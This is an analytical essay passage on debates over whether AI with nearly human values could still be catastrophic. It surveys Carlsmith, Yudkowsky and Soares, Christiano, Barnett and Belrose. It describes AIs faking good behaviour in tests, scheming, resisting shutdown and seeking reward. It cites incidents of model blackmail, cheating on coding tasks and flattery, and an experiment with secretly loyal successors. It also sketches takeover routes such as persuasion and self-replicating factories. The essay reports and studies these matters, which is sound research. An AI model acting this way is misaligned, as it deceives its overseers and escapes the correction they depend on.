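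Making a rule absolute creates other problems. An AI that gave infinite weight to honesty might focus entirely on the tiny chance that any given sentence was a lie, and get nothing done. Carlsmith therefore thinks rules need limited weight. But if the weight is too low, the AI will break the rule whenever the stakes are high enough.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that corrigibility originally meant having no such conflict between plans and rules. He expects ordinary training to direct most of an AI's planning towards finishing its task, which would make an order to stop an obstacle. He would rather give the AI the aim of keeping its overseers in control. An AI with nearly this aim might want people to correct the remaining error, because correcting it would give them more control. Developers would still have to instil the aim, and training might produce a desire for reward instead.

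The two sides also disagree about how far an AI will have to go beyond its training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence will constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training, because it is smarter and has more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to finish making an AI more capable while it has no chance to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly before giving it more responsibility. He admits that an AI might fake good behaviour during those tests, and that strange motives would make its behaviour harder to predict. Relying on superintelligences with drives that nobody understands might work, he says, but "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it". He hopes less capable AIs will follow instructions well enough to help researchers find a safer method first.

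### Evidence from how models have behaved

That hope depends on how reliable AIs are as they become more capable. In 2025, Carlsmith guessed that if future systems followed instructions about as reliably as chatbots did then, people could safely get a lot of valuable work out of them. Even if a few copies of a model went rogue on unusual inputs, he expected that most of the others could help deal with them.

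Carlsmith took some comfort from how models had behaved up to then. They sometimes deceived people or resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task or trying to be helpful. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for the sake of a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He also complained that people who worry about alignment count failures such as Sydney, Microsoft's erratic 2023 chatbot, as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't count the scarcity of such failures as evidence that it is easy.

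A reader objected in a comment on the essay that good behaviour by today's systems is weak evidence about much smarter ones. An AI that wanted only reward would work well as long as it could not escape its developers' control, and might stop once it could escape.

Carlsmith himself lists reasons why a record of obedience might not last. An AI with a better chance of gaining power has more temptation to try, and having more options may reveal that its refusal to misbehave was shallow. An AI that could do more damage also needs to be more reliable, so a failure rate that is tolerable in a chatbot could be disastrous in a system able to take over. His observations also date from 2025, so they provide little evidence about more capable models released since.

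### Whether slight care would leave people a share

If an AI escaped human control and took over, people's survival might depend on whether it cared about them at all. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with goals unrelated to people would kill everyone, partly because it would take the energy in Earth's living things even if it already had the Sun's. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thinks taking them apart would probably be easier for the AI than guarding against whatever they built next.

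The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a reply to the post. He thinks an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but puts the probability nearer 50% than 99%. By his estimate, killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only between a billionth and a trillionth. For comparison, Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. He also argues that even a moderately advanced civilization could protect itself from human interference using less than a trillionth of its resources. Because both amounts are so small, a tiny preference for people to live, or to die, would determine whether the AI killed them.

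Christiano thinks an AI could quite plausibly have a tiny preference for people to live. Humans are the only example of highly intelligent minds, and he estimates that they would collectively use more than a millionth of their resources to satisfy the wishes of weaker creatures. AIs also learn to imitate humans, and training rewards them for seeming kind. Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness depended on many accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their inability to track exactly who was related to whom. Christiano replies that if so many separate causes can each produce some kindness, it is probably not very rare. He finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, but developers keep training AIs as they get smarter. Enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

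Soares concedes that people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thinks there are many more ways to get this wrong than right. An AI might grant people's wishes literally, so that only the most careful wishers came out alive and well. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares also doubts that people are kind in the sense Christiano's argument requires. He expects that if we met a young alien civilization, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

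Christiano's objection treats care for people as one of the values an AI could nearly get right. An AI with a wrong idea of happiness would care about people a great deal, so it is unlikely to kill them out of indifference, but it might want to change them. His argument does not cover this case, since he explicitly allows that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with their own. Even if he is right about survival, people might keep only a tiny share of the universe while the AI used the rest for its own goals. He regards handing over that much as a very serious decision.

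### When many systems hold power

Most of these arguments assume a single AI in control. Several AIs with different wrong values would not necessarily produce a better future. If one filled its part of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, people would be no better off than if paperclips filled all of it. Carlsmith has noticed that many people expect a balance of power to help even when nobody involved shares their values, but as of 2024 he had found no strong argument for this.

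But competition could make a takeover less attractive. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and a human-run world offers it 2% of what it could get by ruling alone. If failure is worth nothing to it, a solo takeover is worth attempting at any chance of success above 2%. If it needs nine partners and they all split the gains equally, its share falls to 10%, so the chance of success has to exceed 20%.

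In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one reader argued that AIs would usually do better by trading than by fighting. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy a huge number of them, without risking a war against everyone whose plans it threatened, including other AIs. People already live among others who don't share their values, and attempts at world conquest are rare. If war came, the reader expected each side to include both humans and AIs.

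Another reader replied that AIs could take over without fighting. Trade and law protect people only while they have something to trade and a say in what the law allows. AIs might spread an ideology that persuaded people to give up their food to support a growing robot economy. Or they might lobby for a law that let self-replicating factories release unlimited heat, then cover the ocean floor with these factories until the seas boiled.

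AIs might also cooperate with each other more readily than the trading argument assumes. Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent, even if people tried to play them off against each other. If they could make binding promises, they might all gain by merging their goals into one compromise and pursuing it together. Carlsmith replies that this prediction about real systems needs its own evidence.

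## Which objections to alien goals also defeat the near-miss argument

Critics of the case for AI catastrophe have mostly attacked the claim that AI goals are alien from the start. They often raise five objections. Any of these could refute that claim without refuting the near-miss argument, because that argument starts with an AI that has already learned most of what people value.

### Human concepts, learned early

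A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, so it needs some grasp of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before developers train it to be an assistant. Carlsmith thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape the model's goals. Researchers who look inside models often find patterns that match human concepts, though Carlsmith warns that they are more likely to notice patterns they can understand. The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose argues that almost all the training data comes from people and is "dripping with human values and concepts".

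The usual reply is that an AI could understand a value without holding it, as a con artist understands trust. On their book's website, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that human-like concepts might become mixed into an AI's drives, and that some drives loosely related to those concepts might even survive in a superintelligence. But they make the near-miss argument that most such outcomes would end badly for people, because "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". Although Yudkowsky says the book does not rely heavily on value fragility, he and Soares turn to this argument once they grant that human writing might influence an AI's drives.

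### What Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed about

The longest public argument about understanding human values and caring about them followed Matthew Barnett's essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett argued that GPT-4's good behaviour should make researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, more optimistic about alignment. He did not accuse them of predicting that AIs would fail to understand people. A model could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or not reveal them, so developers would need an explicit function that they could use to evaluate any outcome about as well as an ordinary person could.

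Barnett quotes several talks and papers in which MIRI researchers treated building this function as a hard problem in itself. In a 2017 talk, Soares gave the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about. Barnett thinks GPT-4 is well on the way to providing this function, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome is good. Developers would still have to make an AI care about the answers.

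Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said he had always thought the hard part was getting a value into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disclaimed the view Yudkowsky was attacking.

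Other readers tried to work out what the two still disagreed about. One suggested that a language model makes the AI's goal much easier to specify, because it could be as short as "do what this model says is good". Another replied that "phone a random stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger would be slower than the AI and would lack the context, whereas a language model built into the AI could draw on everything the AI knew.

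The near-miss argument depends on how accurately a function has to specify human values. Barnett asks for roughly the accuracy of an average person and considers a much higher standard unreasonable. That accuracy may well be enough for an assistant that uses the function to check its plans, but it is much less reassuring if a powerful optimizer searches for the outcome the function rates highest. Even if Barnett is right that GPT-4 made human values much easier to specify, maximizing the specification could still be dangerous.

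### Text about AI that changes what AI does

The gap between knowing and caring would matter less if reading about good behaviour made a model behave well. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the models read about AI. Each model read 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer and better texts.

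The researchers trained one model on this text unchanged. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering mentions of other intelligent non-humans, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. They trained two more on the unchanged text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of documents, AIs facing high-stakes decisions chose the harmful option, and in the other they chose the good option, often after considering the harmful one.

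The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. The misaligned action always offered something that would tempt an AI with its own goals, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In one scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model designs its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

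| What the model read | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unchanged text plus stories of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unchanged text plus stories of aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and it worked equally well on scenarios that no document covered. Much of the difference survived training as an assistant. After that training, and when also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model initially trained on unchanged text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one initially trained with added documents about aligned AIs. Adding a much smaller set of documents in only the last 1% of the initial training worked almost as well as including documents throughout, with final rates of 15.2% and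 13.2% respectively.

Oddly, after training as an assistant, the model first trained on text about misaligned AIs behaved better than the one trained on unchanged text, and the model trained on text about aligned AIs got slightly worse. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of unsafe behaviour makes it misbehave in many other ways. They lowered the models' scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per model, and their models are far less capable than the leading ones. Their test, choosing between two written options, is also much simpler than acting over many steps.

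The experiment is good evidence that text affects a model's choices as well as its knowledge, which strengthens the objection from human writing. It is weaker evidence about near misses, because one option in every scenario is plainly worse. The test can detect an AI that would betray its developers when it builds a successor, but not one that sincerely did its best and passed on a slightly wrong idea of happiness.

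### Evolution and upbringing

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who love ice cream and use contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to be just as poor at giving an AI the goal its developers intended.

Carlsmith points out that selection could not have made people want genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. An AI already has a concept of honesty when developers start training it to be honest. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that selection can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think it has more in common with how a brain learns, and so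 with upbringing, than with selection. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

In reply, researchers at MIRI again separate understanding from caring. In a passage Barnett quotes from their technical agenda, they note that people do not turn against contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. But people learned this when their drives were already in place. The example shows that understanding a goal late does not make anyone adopt it, but it leaves open whether training would miss a goal that the learner understood from the beginning.

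One reader of the book suggested animal breeding as a closer comparison, since breeders, like developers, choose what to select for. The comparison supports the critics, because breeders have produced reliably friendly dogs. But breeding has also produced near misses. Breeders who selected for flat faces got them, but many of those dogs struggle to breathe, even though most of the breeders presumably cared about that too.

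### Counting possible goals

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a different argument for alien goals. The argument is that a superintelligence could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Without a strong reason to think that training favours those few, we should expect a superintelligence to have one of the others.

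Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. Suppose a network is trained to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that get the 992 examples right, the fraction that also get most other sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Networks do learn to add, although the counting argument predicts that they would memorize the examples and fail on everything else. Researchers have also deliberately trained image classifiers to fail on new pictures, and the failing networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so we can't explain why networks generalize by saying that bad solutions are out of reach.

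Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility the same probability if you have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If you only distinguish between something happening and not happening, the principle gives every event a 50% chance. Their main target is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while it plans to seize power. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

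Defenders of counting reply that goals should not all get equal weight. Simple functions correspond to many more settings of a network's parameters than complex ones do, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks learn to add. The defenders still expect most goals that do well in training to differ from the intended one. A sceptic responded with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to correct this. Defenders replied that the agent was too simple to deceive anyone, whereas a capable AI with any goal could behave well during training to protect that goal.

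Nearly every trained system has some error, so we can expect training to leave some without counting goals. But the claim that this error will probably be fatal because the safe target is narrow relies on counting, so Belrose and Pope's objection applies to near misses too. Cross and colleagues encountered the same difficulty when they found that the probability of catastrophic values depends on the language used to describe them. The near-miss argument then has to rely on search, since an optimizer may find a flaw however rare such flaws are.

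In Belrose and Pope's own example, a hospital system asks a language model for N plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. As N grows, they expect the system to choose useless plans, such as cleaning the operating room over and over without ever operating, rather than plans to hack the classifier or blackmail the hospital. If they are right, a strong search on an inner goal need not produce a schemer. But the patient still goes untreated, as extremal Goodhart predicts.

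### Good behaviour in new cases

The most direct evidence against alien goals is that models usually behave well in situations their training did not include. Carlsmith takes "human-like" to mean mostly this kind of generalization, since what matters is how the whole system behaves, not whether its parts resemble ours. A program that sorts pictures of cats can meet this standard without matching human judgement on every picture or resisting every image designed to fool it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 could be faking its ethics, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes naturally, as many other properties of trained models do. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that AIs smarter than people will be easy to align.

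Training may also remove partial errors. Pessimists have argued that nothing pushes an AI with half of human values to acquire the rest, but one critic replied that training does. A model that has learned never to lie, but not that one may lie to Nazis, will lose reward when such a case arises. Feedback can become more precise as the mistakes become subtler. This works only for mistakes that show up during training, so the remaining near misses will tend to be in cases nobody tested.

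Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, are the standard counterexample to good generalization. Belrose is unimpressed by them because she would expect well-meaning human minds running on a computer to fail in the same way in the same situation. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect that superintelligences will routinely face inputs selected to make them fail. That answer is weaker for near misses, because an AI's own search for the best plan can find the errors in its values without an adversary.

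One commenter on Barnett's 2023 essay accepted that current models care about people's preferences but doubted that a powerful AI would care robustly. By "robustly" he meant that the AI would want nothing else, would not mistake approval for what people really want, and would keep caring under far more optimization pressure. An AI could behave well in every ordinary case and still fail any one of these tests.

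### Faults that people recognize

Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents that they think fit a theory of alien drives. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. Carlsmith also saw mostly recognizable motives behind the misbehaviour. But some published transcripts of models' reasoning gave him a creepy impression of a strange mind, and he thinks it quite plausible that a full understanding of these systems would reveal alien motives.

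A reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* called the issue of alien preferences a red herring. The reader would also expect a high risk of disaster if one human became superintelligent, because that person would have preferences the reader didn't share, and probably selfish ones. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues argue that since Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, they should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people. The near-miss argument casts doubt on both kinds of superintelligence, at least if either could optimize the world without opposition. At least one of the listed faults, ChatGPT's flattery, is a near miss anyway.

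### The objections against each route

The table shows how far each objection, if it is correct, would protect people from an AI that starts with nearly human values.

| Objection | Maximization | Reflection | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text supplies human concepts early | No. A hard search can exploit a slightly wrong version of a human concept | Partly. The AI may extend its concepts as people would, but it may also give some up for a tidier principle | Partly. A successor that reads human text learns the concepts afresh, but its builder's grades can distort them |
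| Training can aim at a concept that selection could not | No. Developers can aim at happiness and get something close to it | No. It concerns the values that training instils, not what the AI later concludes | Partly. An AI can aim its successor at a concept, but it will use its own version |
| Counting goals proves nothing about likely ones | Partly. It removes one reason to expect a fatal error, but a search can still find a rare one | Partly. Many principles may fit the AI's judgements without a strange one being likely | Partly. It answers guesses about possible errors, but not drift that researchers have measured |
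| Aligned behaviour generalizes well | Yes, if it extends to the plans that the AI rates highest | Yes, if it extends to cases that make the AI revise its values | Yes, if it extends to how each AI trains the next and errors do not add up |
| Misbehaviour serves recognizable goals | No. A wish for approval is familiar, but the world that best satisfies it may not be | No. Familiar motives can conflict, and the AI may resolve the conflict by dropping one | No. Flattery is familiar too, and continual preference training can strengthen it |

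The first three objections mainly support the claim that an AI would start with nearly human values, which people who make the near-miss argument already accept. Good generalization is the only objection that could block all three routes, but it would have to extend much further than anyone has observed. Suppose an AI judges 99.9% of plans correctly and wrongly gives the other 0.1% a very high score. If it considers one plan at a time, it will make a bad choice about once in 1,000 decisions. If it picks the best of 1,000 plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, in which case it will choose an overrated one. With 10,000 plans, a bad choice is almost certain, even though the AI judges each plan as accurately as before.

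Real errors need not work this way. An AI may overrate bad plans only slightly, so that good ones still score higher, or it may notice that a plan looks suspiciously good. It may also be corrigible and never search for the world it rates highest. But we can't tell from a record of good behaviour in ordinary use which of these would happen under a much harder search.

### Whether the near-miss argument can be refuted

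Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could count against. If models behave badly, that supports the theory, and if they behave well, they may be playing a role. By the same reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone. Sharing cookies is compatible with many motives, but nobody should take the poisoning idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

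The charge may be even more serious for near misses. An AI with near-miss values agrees with people in ordinary cases by definition, so good behaviour in those cases cannot count against it. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to alien goals, 30% to a dangerous near miss and 20% to safe values, and thinks a year of good behaviour has a 50% chance if the goals are alien and a 90% chance otherwise. After such a year, the probabilities should be about 36%, 39% and 26%. Alien goals have become less probable, but a near miss has become more probable and is still one and a half times as likely as safe values. Someone who retreats from alien goals to near misses in this way can treat all good behaviour as support for their new position.

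Some readers reject the demand for direct evidence. One noted that dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, and that logical arguments still count. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* describes AI safety as a field that does not yet have a shared theory. Disagreement within the field does not much reduce the writer's concern, but it makes the writer wary of assigning high probabilities to doom.

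Barnett and colleagues do not ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence. They ask that a theory about superintelligence also predict something about weaker systems. They expect many intermediate stages, and compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method tested on AIs too weak to win must still work, the first time, on one that could. Even if they are right about the final step, the near-miss argument makes predictions about systems that researchers can study now, and several kinds of result would count against it:

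- As a system searches harder against a learned score, independent judges keep preferring its answers, or their ratings level off without falling. So far the ratings have usually risen and then fallen, although better judges reduce the damage.
- Researchers make small, varied changes to an AI's values and let it design policies in a simulated society. As its options widen, people continue to rate the results nearly as highly as those of an unaltered AI.
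- Models that start with small planted errors in their values deliberate at length, and most of them correct the errors or reach conclusions that people accept.
- Each model in a long line trains the next without restarting from the original or receiving outside correction, and its aims stay the same in tests that run over many decisions.

The commenter who asked for robust caring would also become more optimistic if developers could make language models that resist jailbreaks without extra filters on inputs or outputs. That would show that good behaviour can survive a deliberate search for failures, though a human attacker searches far less widely than a superintelligence could.

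These results should lower the probability of a fatal near miss, and lower it more if they held as the pressure grew. They would not be conclusive, because a flaw might appear only under more pressure than anyone had applied. But Barnett and colleagues' charge would be fair against a defender of the argument who would not change their mind after any of these results.
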